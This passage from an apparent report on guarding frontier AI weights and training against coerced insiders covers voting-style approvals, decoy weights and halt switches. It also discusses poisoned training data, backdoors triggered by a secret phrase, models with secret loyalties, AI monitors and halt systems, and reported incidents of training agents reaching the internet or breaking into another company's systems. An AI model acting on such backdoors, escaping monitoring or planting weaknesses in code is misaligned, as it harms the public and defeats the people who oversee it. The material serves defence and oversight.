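These results are much better than those of the 2018 study, and probably more relevant, because TRIP lets people see for themselves which credential is real. But nobody threatened the participants, and they voted within minutes of registering, so the study can't show whether someone would remember two years later, with a coercer present, which envelope held the real credential.

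A 10 percent error rate would be too high for custodians. If three of them had to approve a release and each had a 10 percent chance of using a fake credential by mistake, 27 percent of legitimate releases would fail. At 100 individual approvals a year, the company would also get about ten false alarms. But the 10 percent rate comes from first-time users in a park, and custodians who practise every few months should do far better.

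A cheating kiosk is also harder to catch when few people use it. If each voter has a 10 percent chance of reporting the kiosk, it has less than a 1 percent chance of fooling 50 voters in a row, but a 59 percent chance of fooling five custodians. Even if all five had received security instruction and noticed at the 47 percent rate, the kiosk would still fool them about 4 percent of the time, so a company would have to inspect it as well.

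### Voting again after the coercer has gone

In another approach, which needs no fake credentials, the voter votes as the coercer demands and votes again later, and only her last vote counts. Estonia, which has held online elections since 2005, uses this approach. It is easy to understand and doesn't require the voter to lie.

Krips and Willemson point out that a coercer can stop a voter from replacing her coerced vote by staying with her until voting closes. Under the Estonian rules they describe, online voting ended two hours before the polling stations closed on the last day of advance voting, so that a coerced voter could still cancel her online vote by voting on paper. A coercer could also prevent her from voting again by keeping her identity card until the election was over.

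*VoteAgain* (2020) describes a system that hides whether someone has voted a second time, and proves it coercion resistant assuming the authorities are honest. According to Qiao and colleagues, later researchers found some of the paper's assumptions flawed. This system, too, needs a period at the end of voting when nobody is coercing the voter.

In 2024 Rosario Giustolisi and colleagues published Loki, which was supposed to remove that need. A trusted server keeps a public record of encrypted ballots for each voter and adds meaningless ones as noise. The voter's secret is the list of ballots in her record that she cast freely. She encrypts this list and sends it with each new ballot. Under threat she gives a wrong list, and the server ignores the ballot that comes with it. She can therefore vote freely before the coercer arrives and still have that vote counted.

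Qiao and colleagues found that the list is easy to guess. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95 percent of the people who voted online did so only once. If a voter's record contains two ballots and she cast at most one of them, there are three possible lists: the first ballot, the second, or neither. The coercer can try all three by casting one ballot with each. Based on the Estonian figures, this succeeds at least 80 percent of the time if the coercer has time to cast three ballots, and at least 27 percent if there is time for only one. After a correct guess, the server treats the coercer's ballot as genuine and updates its list. The voter no longer knows the right list, so she can't undo the coercer's vote.

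Loki also fails to protect a voter whom a coercer orders not to vote. The server always adds at least one ballot to each voter's record, so if the record contains only one at the end, the coercer knows that she obeyed. A voter who disobeys can't produce such a record.

Loki's designers had published a security proof, but it used their own definition of coercion resistance. That definition assumed that the server would always recognise a coerced ballot, which was the claim that most needed proof.

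### Why the secret has to come first

Qiao and colleagues then proved that no small change would have fixed Loki. Their theorem covers systems in which a voter's last valid ballot counts and a signal in each ballot shows the authorities whether she cast it freely. It also assumes that the authorities always accept an honest voter's first signal, and that one voter's ballots don't affect the checks on another's. Qiao and colleagues believe that every known coercion-resistant system fits this description.

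A voting system that lets a coerced voter seem to obey must either restrict when during the election her private moment can come or rely on a secret that she and the authorities agreed on beforehand. Otherwise, a coercer can defeat her evasion strategy with a probability that longer keys won't remove.

If no secret was established before the election, a coercer who has taken the voter's signing key can produce a first signal as good as hers. If a later signal can easily override an earlier one, the coercer waits until she has voted and then overrides her vote. If it can't, the coercer votes first and locks her out.

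CR-Loki, the repair proposed in the same paper, gives each voter a random credential at registration, as the 2005 scheme does. At each time step, the server also posts a ballot for each voter who hasn't sent one, so the length of a voter's record reveals nothing. CR-Loki requires more trust in the server, which sees the credentials unencrypted.

The theorem is about elections, but the reasoning should also hold for custodians, and it supports the earlier advice to set panic passwords before any threat arises. A kidnapper who has the custodian's device, PIN and fingerprint can do everything the device allows, so a forced approval looks the same as a free one unless it also requires a secret that the custodian can lie about.

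A 24-hour delay works somewhat like re-voting, because a custodian who approves a release under threat in the morning can withdraw the approval in the evening. The delay has the same last-minute weakness as re-voting, since the coercer can stay with the custodian until it runs out.

### Five voters are not a crowd

Election systems hide a voter among many others, and that protection depends on the coercer not knowing how the others voted. In an extreme case described by Juels and colleagues, the coercer knows that everyone else will vote Republican, so a single Democratic vote in the total must come from the victim. No cryptography can prevent this, because the coercer needs only the published result.

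How much a crowd hides is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no vote in which the coercer sees the total. In the coin-toss game, the coercer's best chance of guessing correctly is

½ + m/2

where m is the probability of the most likely number of yes votes among the other voters. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, the coercer is right 50.04 percent of the time with a million of them, 54 percent with 100, and 69 percent with four.

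At the imaginary company, three of five custodians must approve a release, and all votes are secret. If a coercer threatens one custodian, who refuses anyway, the table gives the coercer's chance of correctly guessing whether that custodian obeyed. It assumes that the coercer may already control other custodians, who approve as told, and that each remaining custodian has a 10 percent chance of approving the improper request by mistake.

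| Other custodians under the coercer's control | If the coercer sees only whether the release goes ahead | If the coercer also sees the number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Two | 91% | 91% |

The company should keep the number of approvals secret. A coercer who has reached only one custodian then learns almost nothing from a failed release, because it would probably have failed even if that custodian had obeyed. But a coercer who also controls two other custodians needs only one more approval. If the coercer knows that the remaining two will refuse, a failed release proves that the victim disobeyed.

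When the coercer sees only the outcome, their chance of correctly guessing whether the victim obeyed is ½ + d/2, where d is the chance that the victim's vote decides the outcome. The more likely a refusal is to save the weights, the more likely it is to expose the refuser, and better cryptography can't fix this. Voters in a national election don't face this problem because they want their ballots counted even though one ballot almost never decides the result, whereas a custodian under threat refuses in order to decide it.

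If the coercer threatens exactly three custodians and the release fails, secrecy still hides which of them refused. That may not protect them much, since a violent coercer can punish all three.

Random failures would give a victim some cover, as spurious ballots do in an election, but they are disruptive. If the company cancelled a fifth of all approved releases at random, a coercer in the worst case above would still guess correctly 90 percent of the time whether the victim had obeyed. Thoroughly reviewing every release, as described earlier, gives the same cover with less disruption.

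### Fake weights and false keys

Some coercers don't want an approval at all. They want the file, and will know whether they got it.

The company could keep decoy weights, such as those of an older model, for a threatened engineer to hand over. A kidnapper in the engineer's home couldn't check 2 terabytes of weights on the spot, because running a model that size takes several expensive AI chips working together. But anyone who can rent the chips could check the weights within hours. If the real model answers 90 percent of exam questions correctly and the decoy 80 percent, a coercer using 400 questions would mistake one for the other only about once in 500 attempts. At 1,000 tokens a question and RAND's price of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the test would cost less than $2.

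A better decoy would pass more tests, but one that passed them all would be another frontier model, just as useful to the coercer. At best, a decoy delays the coercer by a few hours and alerts the company that someone has taken it. The delay helps if it lets police reach the family first. Otherwise, the coercer discovers the trick while still holding the hostages.

Deniable encryption, which Ran Canetti and colleagues introduced in 1997, lets someone give a false explanation of an encrypted message. The simplest kind adds a secret key to a secret number, with the total wrapping around at 101 as in the earlier example of secret sharing. If the secret number is 42 and the key is 70, the result is 11. If a coercer asks about the 11, the owner can say that the number was 17 and the key was 95, which also give 11.

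For this to work on a long file, the key has to be as long as the file. A custodian would have to produce a 2-terabyte false key, when everyone in the field knows that companies use 256-bit keys. Juels and colleagues observe that deniable encryption doesn't solve coercion in elections, because a coercer can choose in advance the random values that the victim would later need to lie about.

Disk encryption programs such as VeraCrypt offer a more practical version, in which one password opens harmless files and another opens hidden ones. This can protect a journalist whose documents nobody knows about. An AI company can't deny having a model that millions of people use, so a coercer who finds only harmless files will ask for the other password.

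Honey encryption has a different purpose, which is to protect data encrypted with weak passwords. Ari Juels, one of the designers of the 2005 voting scheme, and Thomas Ristenpart proposed it in 2014. Decrypting with a wrong password gives believable false data instead of gibberish, so a thief who tries every password can't tell which result is real. This works well for credit card numbers, because any 16 digits that follow a few rules look genuine. To protect weights this way, a company would need a program that could turn any random string into the weights of a convincing model, and nobody knows how to do that without training one. Weights encrypted with a proper 256-bit key don't need this protection, because a thief couldn't try every key.

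A coerced insider can pass off a fake value as a short random secret, such as a single key share or an approval credential, as long as the coercer has nothing to test it against.

### Approvals that work like ballots

Within these limits, fake credentials could still be used in approving releases. At the imaginary company, each custodian would visit a guarded room without phones, receive one real credential and make as many fake ones as they liked. Either kind would produce the same confirmation on the screen, but only an approval with the real credential would count towards the three required.

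Unlike an ordinary panic password, the 2005 scheme lets the talliers count the fake credentials after the mixing without learning who used them. That is enough for a company to cancel the release and send help to all five custodians. No administrator can be forced to reveal who gave the warning, because none of them knows. The talliers would have to be separate machines controlled by different people, so that no one person could decrypt an approval before the mixing.

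CR-Loki suggests a way to keep a coercer who watches the network from learning who has acted and when. Every custodian's device could send an encrypted message each hour, whether or not its owner had done anything. Five devices would send 120 messages in total during the 24-hour delay, a negligible load.

Grewal and colleagues propose a different system, which may suit custodians better than it suits voters. A threatened voter can hand over her real credential and later vote as she wishes. If she and the coercer cast different votes with that credential, the talliers cancel both. The published result includes the number of cancelled votes, so everyone can see whether there was enough coercion to change the outcome. Grewal and colleagues call this coercion evidence.

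In an election, cancelling a coerced vote leaves the victim without a vote. A custodian who has approved a release under threat wants the approval cancelled, so that it doesn't count towards the three required. The custodian needn't lie or remember which credential is fake, but does need a private moment to cancel before the delay ends. The method also catches a thief who has secretly copied a credential, provided that custodians answer every request with an explicit yes or no. A dishonest custodian could falsely claim coercion, but would achieve no more than by refusing to approve the release.

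All of this fails if the coercer can get a receipt, and ordinary office software routinely produces receipts. An email thanking a custodian for approving a request is a receipt, and so is a history page on the approval website. A comment box can also provide one, because a coercer could order the custodian to type an odd phrase and then look for it. Threshold signatures carry a similar risk, because a coercer could test a custodian's part of a signature much as they could test a key share. The devices should encrypt these signature parts before sending them, and only sealed hardware should be able to check them.

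The company's own record of who approved what is the hardest receipt to give up, because investigators need it. The company could encrypt this log so that only a quorum of people who are not custodians could open it after an incident. A coercer would then have to threaten a second group of people to read it.

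## Protecting training runs and deployment switches

A coercer who wants a model to behave differently, or to stop working, doesn't need a copy of the weights. Output limits and release approvals don't help, because no file has to leave the enclave. The company can also release a corrupted model and not discover the damage for months. But it still controls the system, so it can often reverse the change once someone finds it.

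Thiergart and colleagues therefore want to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model or its ingredients without authorization, and availability means that the company can use them when it needs to. These two goals can conflict, as in the always/never problem in nuclear weapons, because letting anyone stop a system also makes it easy to stop for bad reasons.

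### Where one person could act

The table lists eight points where one threatened employee could do serious harm. The objective is the rule that scores a model's answers during training. System instructions are text the company puts before every conversation.

| Point | What a coercer might want | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned examples | A record of who added what, and a second person who reads samples |
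| Training code | A hidden change to the run | Two-person review, signing and builds that others can repeat |
| Objective | A model that favours someone | Review by another team and a short trial run |
| Saved copies | A swapped or deleted checkpoint | Signed copies in storage that nobody can overwrite |
| System instructions | A political or commercial slant | Servers that load only text with two signatures |
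| Safety filters | Dangerous answers for one customer | Frequent test requests from another team |
| Release | An unreviewed version in public use | Release in stages, with automatic return to the last approved version |
| Halt command | An outage, or no halt when one is needed | One person can stop, several must restart |

Baseline controls from RAND would let only authorised staff start or change a training run. But a coerced insider is already authorised, so changes also need someone else's approval.

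### Poisoned data and a reversed objective

Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoning and people have reviewed what the software flags. They would also record which version of the software screened each item, so that the company can recheck old data when the software improves. They concede that the best current screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

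These rules are for data from outside, but a coerced employee can write poisoned documents inside the company. Suppose the later stages of training use 10 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. Reviewers who read 1,000 at random have only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. If they read 4 percent of the documents, they are almost certain to see at least one, and would have a 63 percent chance of spotting the poison even if they recognised only one poisoned document in ten. Reading that many would take about 6,700 hours at a minute per document, or roughly four people's work for a year. A record of who contributed each document makes the review more worthwhile, because after finding one poisoned document the company can remove everything else from the same person.

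A very small mistake in the objective can do more damage than poisoned data. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model on human ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run that was going wrong, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

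That change was accidental and its effects were obvious. A coerced researcher would probably choose something subtler, such as a small bonus for answers that favour one company. Before a long run, a team that didn't write the objective should therefore train a small model on it and read the results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. If those documents include the exact objective, reviewers can compare it with the one in use.

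### Builds that others can repeat

The weight enclave requires signed code. A signature proves who approved a program, but not that the program came from the source code the reviewers read, because a computer first has to translate that code into a form it can run, in a step called a build.

In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into a product made by SolarWinds, an American software company, while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the product with its own key, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. An engineer in charge of a build server could be threatened into inserting malicious code in the same way.

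A reproducible build prevents one person from doing this unnoticed. Two teams separately build the program from the same source code and should get bit-for-bit identical files. They compare the files' fingerprints and sign only if these match. The coercer would need to control someone on each team or get the change past the source code reviewers.

Training is much harder to repeat exactly. Thousands of chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding errors build up. Repeating a whole run would also double its cost, which would have added nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A cheaper check is to repeat the training from one saved checkpoint to the next and see whether the result is close enough to the saved one.

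Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and auditors repeat 20 of them, chosen at random after the run ends. The auditors have about an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one altered stretch if someone tampered with 100, but a 2 percent chance if someone tampered with only one. This method also can't detect poison in the approved data, because repeating the training would reproduce its effects.

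### Logs and saved copies

To work out what a coerced employee changed, investigators need records that neither that employee nor a threatened administrator can edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

An administrator who controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, so that any rewriting of older entries would show. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries, and if each entry includes some random data, the auditor can't learn anything about its contents from the fingerprint.

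RAND's baseline controls include backups that nobody can change, especially backups of logs. Saved copies of the model need the same protection, because a company can't return to a clean copy if a coerced employee has deleted it.

Suppose the imaginary company trains a model for 90 days and saves the 2 terabytes of weights once a day, which takes 180 terabytes of storage. On day 80, it discovers that someone corrupted the run on day 30. It can go back to the copy from day 29 and repeat 51 days of work. If it had kept only the last two weeks of copies, all of them would be corrupted and it would have to start again. Storing the copies costs little compared with repeating 29 days of training, so the company should keep them all until well after release. Deleting a copy early should require a quorum's approval and a delay.

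### The edit to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Two days later xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system instructions, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and requiring Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, and did not suggest that anyone had acted under threat.

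xAI said the person had circumvented its review process for such changes. IT-Online lists what the company promised to do about it. It would publish Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the instructions without review. It would also set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

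This was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too. The Decoder (2025) draws the same parallel. After February, xAI had good reason to make the review impossible to skip, but evidently did not.

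The promise about checks is the most useful one, if software enforces it. The servers that run the model should refuse any instructions that lack valid signatures from two people. Threatening a single engineer would then not be enough to make the servers accept an instruction.

Publishing the instructions helps only if the published text matches the text in use. Someone who can edit the live version without updating GitHub can still make a secret change. The servers could prevent this by regularly publishing a fingerprint of the instructions they have loaded, which anyone could compare with the public copy.

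Publication also doesn't cover the rest of the software. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in some replies, and xAI blamed an update to other code, which had been live for 16 hours.

Both changes that xAI blamed in May and July produced answers so strange that users complained within hours. A coercer who wanted to make Grok slightly more favorable to one government would be much harder to catch. One partial remedy is to ask the live model the same several hundred questions on disputed subjects every day and compare its answers with those of the approved version.

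### Releasing a little at a time

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. A staged release limits this kind of damage. A company might give a new model to 1 percent of users for a day, then to 10 percent, and then to everyone. If the rate of bad answers rises above a set level, the servers automatically return to the last approved version. A coerced release engineer, acting alone, shouldn't be able to skip a stage or change that level.

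Staged release protects well against a crude change forced through in a hurry, but poorly against a backdoor planted during training. Suppose a crude change makes the model misbehave in one conversation in 10,000, and the first stage includes 100,000 conversations. The company should see about ten bad conversations, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. But if a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, the bad behaviour may not occur at any stage until the coercer uses the phrase.

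Safety filters are easier to test. Every hour, a separate team can send harmless stand-ins for forbidden requests through every route to the model, and raise an alarm if one gets an answer. At Anthropic, contractors had a route to a model without its biology filter for about two weeks. Hourly tests would probably have revealed the missing filter on the first day, if the testers had known the route existed.

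Returning to an old version can also be dangerous. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after it installed new software on only seven of eight servers. Its engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from those seven, which made the losses worse because all eight servers could then run the faulty old code. A coercer might also demand a return to an old version because it has a known weakness. When a company fixes a serious flaw, it should revoke its approval of the versions that contain the flaw.

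### One person to stop, three to restart

The number of people needed for an operation should depend on what happens if someone misuses it. For most models, it makes sense to let any one of many people stop the model and to require several people to restart it. American missile crews have a similar arrangement, in which other crews can delay a launch that one crew has ordered.

| Event | Immediate cost | Can the company undo it? |
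|---|---|---|
| False stop | Idle chips, lost sales and users without a service | Mostly, by restarting |
| Blocked stop | A harmful model keeps running | Often not, if it has already attacked systems or given dangerous help |
| Forced restart | A model that someone stopped for good reason runs again | Yes, if someone notices and stops it before it does harm |

Suppose 30 employees of the imaginary company can each stop its model, and each does so once in ten years by mistake or under threat. At $1 million per false stop, the three false stops a year cost $3 million. Suppose also that a real emergency happens every two years, and that finding a second person to approve the stop would take 20 minutes. If the model does $1 million of harm a minute, waiting for the second approval costs an average of $10 million a year. On these invented figures, letting one person stop the model is cheaper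 as long as the harm in an emergency exceeds $300,000 a minute.

A coercer would have to silence all 30 people or break the switch to block a stop, and would need three of the five custodians to force a restart. The person who stopped the model must not be able to restart it alone, because a coercer could make them reverse their decision.

This arrangement works badly when the coercer wants to stop the model. A hostile government might want a service that hospitals rely on to fail during a crisis, or a criminal might have bet that the company's share price would fall. The coercer then needs only one victim. By the earlier estimate, three custodians take 94 minutes on average to approve a request, and the victim could stop the model again as soon as the custodians had restarted it.

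The company can reduce this danger without making genuine stops much slower. One person's order could switch a public service to the previous approved model instead of turning it off. The company could require anyone who has used the switch to get a colleague's agreement before using it again that week. Turning off the whole service, including the older model, could require two of the 30 people. One person should be able to stop a training run completely, because nobody outside the company depends on it from hour to hour.

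### How OpenAI halts a research job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models across the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system halts a job by sending its identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because this software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh at every request. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

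The check is outside the researchers' own programs, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. A coerced researcher therefore can't prevent a halt by removing the stop function from their code.

If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is working again. Breaking the switch therefore can't keep a harmful model running, but it would stop all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs at once. This design seems right for research, where a false stop mainly wastes time and money. OpenAI has separate ways to shut down its public services.

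Automated monitors can pause a job themselves if the risk is high enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the 30-minute rule for false alarms mentioned earlier, under which a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. Alerting three teams is safer than alerting one engineer only if no single team can dismiss the alarm, and the published rule doesn't specify whether one can.

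It is even less clear who can lift a halt. OpenAI paused many research jobs after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI's August statement doesn't say who made those decisions or how many people had to agree. If one manager can approve a restart alone, a coercer who wants a job running again needs to threaten only that manager.

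A fast switch also helps only if someone decides quickly to use it. On 20 September an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A 35-second halt would be less than half a percent of that time. The delay was also far longer than the 30 minutes in the August rule, though this alert may not have had top priority. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so a coercer can't delay that stop by threatening the person who would otherwise order it.

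This monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

### Reviews before staff use and public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

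If a model has been corrupted, giving it to staff may matter more than releasing it to the public. During research, the model works in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and source code, and the systems it runs on. A model with a secret loyalty could then use this access to help the person or group it serves, or to plant weaknesses in the code for the next model.

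OpenAI tests a model's behaviour before this step, partly by replaying records of real programming work. It also monitors all internal use of its frontier models, looking especially for attempts to send data out. These measures are meant for models that misbehave on their own, but they could also catch one that a coerced employee had corrupted.

The reviewers depend on test results that other employees produce. A threatened tester could leave out a bad result or run the tests on a clean copy of the model. To guard against this, a second team should repeat a few tests of its own choosing, and the approval should include a cryptographic hash of the exact weights tested. The servers can then block any weights that don't match.

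AI systems increasingly review code and data, which gives a coerced insider another target. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to fool AI reviewers. A company that uses its own model to review changes should also have a different model or a person check them, in case its own is already corrupted.

### When waiting does harm

A 24-hour delay is sensible for exporting weights but could be disastrous for repairing a flaw that attackers are already using. The US standards agency NIST tells organisations to weigh the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response, in a passage that Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft.

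Two large outages show how strict controls can slow a repair. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the buildings, where security measures made it slow to get in and change the equipment. Facebook still thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. In December 2024 a new monitoring service overloaded the systems that manage OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT was down for more than four hours. Engineers soon found the cause, but the overload had locked them out of the tools they needed to fix it, and OpenAI later promised to build an emergency way in.

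Emergency access, which engineers often call "break-glass" access, lets one person act without the usual approvals, so a coercer will want to use it too. Every use should immediately alert people in other teams and at another site, and the person using it must not be able to switch the alert off. Because every use triggers the alert, a coercer has no reason to blame the victim for it, as they might if the victim sent a duress signal. The access should expire within an hour or so and should never allow anyone to export weights, edit training data or delete logs.

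A company could also let changes that make the model safer take effect at once, while changes that loosen its restrictions wait for approval. This works for stopping a job or returning to an approved version. It works less well for filters and system instructions, because a new restriction may be what the coercer wants. The February change to Grok restricted which sources it would use, and a government might threaten an engineer into making a similar change. Someone acting alone should therefore be able to apply only restrictions that the company has approved in advance, such as blocking all questions about a class of weapon.

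Some emergencies will need a repair that nobody has prepared. Two engineers could approve it and send it to 1 percent of users, then to everyone 15 minutes later if nothing went wrong. The change should lapse after 24 hours unless the usual reviewers approve it, so if a coercer had invented the emergency, the servers would automatically go back to the earlier version.

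## Vetting, protecting and supporting the people with access

A coercer needs something to threaten an employee with. A company can't remove the leverage that comes from an employee's love for their children, but it can reduce the leverage that comes from debts, secrets, insecure visas and fear of dismissal. It can also accidentally increase that leverage if it punishes people for the problems it wants them to disclose.

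### Where leverage comes from

| Leverage | What the company can do | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Offer confidential advice and emergency loans | Gambling or spending that the employee hides |
| A secret | Promise in writing that the secret alone won't cost anyone their job | Shame, or the end of a marriage |
| Relatives within a state's reach | Pay for visas and relocation if the family wants to leave | Parents who can't or won't move |
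| Immigration status | Sponsor permanent residence early | Government delays and refusals |
| Fear of dismissal | Guarantee pay and an equivalent job after a report | Staff who don't believe the guarantee |

These kinds of leverage often combine. In the United States, an engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A blackmailer who can get that engineer fired can therefore threaten their right to stay in the country as well as their salary.

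A company is least able to protect employees' relatives who live under the government making the threat, so when it spreads its custodians across countries, it should also consider where their families live. Employees should be free to decline custodian work without giving a reason, because the reason may be something a coercer could use.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US armed forces use the Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. RAND would require an equivalent program at SL4 for everyone with direct access to the weights.

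Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official judges each person's reliability and keeps observing them. Members must let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records, including records about their lives off duty. They must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability.

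ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists what automatically disqualifies someone:

- involvement in the drug trade
- any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a severe substance use disorder
- an alcohol use disorder, if the person refuses or fails treatment
- loss of a security clearance
- loss of the certifying official's confidence.

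The alcohol rule is sensible because it lets people seek treatment without automatically losing their post. The last item is more of a problem for anyone under threat, because they can't know in advance whether the official will lose confidence in them if they admit to being threatened.

The official can suspend a member for up to three months at a time, and up to a year in total, without starting the process of removing them. Permanent removal needs a second official's approval and written reasons. Someone who has lost certification can regain it if the cause no longer exists and they meet the standards again.

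One provision would suit coerced insiders particularly well. A member who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially. If the assault affects their fitness for duty, a medical officer can tell the certifying official to suspend them, without explaining why. Similarly, a threatened engineer could speak to a doctor or an outside lawyer, who would ask the company, without giving a reason, to pause the engineer's access.

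This works only if people often lose access for harmless reasons. If 50 engineers each have two routine pauses a year, for holidays, illness or a change of project, colleagues can infer almost nothing from one more pause on top of those 100. An engineer being coerced also has a believable explanation if the coercer asks why the login has stopped working.

### Five staff sensitivity levels

The draft SL5 standard is the closest thing AI companies have to the nuclear programme. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The company reviews these assignments every year. Higher levels add duties to those of the lower levels.

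| Level | Checks and monitoring | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks, account audits | Confidentiality, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees | Two-person approval rules, notice of travel |
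| SenL-5 | Verified interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, SenL-5. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. If a threat began at a random moment, the next scheduled check at SenL-5 would come six and a half months later on average. RAND's advice for SL3, extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, would cut that to three months. Either interval may be short enough to catch growing debts, but a kidnapper can coerce someone in a single night. The company will have to rely on victims to report most threats.

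Vetting also creates a new risk, because it puts details of engineers' debts, affairs and foreign relatives in one place, where a blackmailer could steal them. The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for people applying for US security clearances. RAND describes how a hacking group based in China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that affected tens of millions of SF-86 records. A company should keep its vetting decision, delete most of the details behind it, and protect whatever remains about as well as it protects the weights.

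### A rule that helped blackmailers

For decades the US government treated gay people as security risks, largely because someone might blackmail them. A Senate subcommittee made this argument in 1950, and its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who had died in 1913. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for excluding people from federal jobs. Thousands of people lost their jobs or resigned.

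The policy gave blackmailers much of the leverage it was meant to guard against. A gay official who reported a blackmail attempt would probably lose their career, which was what the blackmailer was threatening.

Joseph Alsop, an American newspaper columnist, was in a better position. In 1957 the KGB photographed him with a man in a Moscow hotel room and tried to recruit him. Alsop refused, told the American ambassador, left the country and wrote an account for the CIA. He had no government job to lose and remained a prominent columnist until he retired. Reporting the attempt still exposed him, because J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, passed the story to senior officials in Washington.

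The civil service dropped its general ban in 1975, but gay applicants for clearances still faced longer investigations. A Silicon Valley group, High Tech Gays, challenged this in court and lost on appeal in 1990, partly because the judges accepted that hostile intelligence services targeted gay people. President Clinton ended the practice in August 1995 with Executive Order 12968, which prohibits discrimination by sexual orientation in access to classified information. Under the same order, officials may not hold mental health counselling alone against an applicant, and may count it in the applicant's favour.

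The order doesn't fully explain the decline in coerced spying, which began well before 1995 in Herbig's data. But the old policy was plainly self-defeating, and companies can repeat the mistake with rules about drugs, office relationships or mishandled files. RAND suggests that companies at SL3 may warn staff that they will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. That warning may deter a thief, but an extortionist who has already talked someone into copying one file can use it to keep them obedient.

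### Reporting a threat and keeping the job

From SL2 upwards, RAND wants it to be "very easy and blameless" to report a lost or stolen device. A company could treat reports of threats the same way. An employee who reported a threat early would keep their job and salary, and would lose access for a while without disgrace. They would also get an independent lawyer, since the company's lawyers act for the company. Employees should be able to report threats at any hour to someone outside their chain of command. RAND also recommends telling staff how to report outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior manager is involved.

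The promise has to cover small offences. If extortion begins with a minor favour, a scheme that protects only people who have done nothing wrong excludes those who most need it. But a promise that covers everything would let a bribed employee wait to see whether anyone notices and then claim to have been threatened. A reasonable compromise is to protect people who come forward before an investigation starts and before they have helped anyone take the weights or corrupt a model. The US aviation regulator applies a similar limit, generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an accidental, non-criminal violation to a confidential system within ten days.

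Some evidence from other fields suggests that protecting people who report problems increases reporting. After Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. However, many of these concerned minor events, and the controllers were admitting mistakes, whereas a coerced insider may fear what a kidnapper will do if they report.

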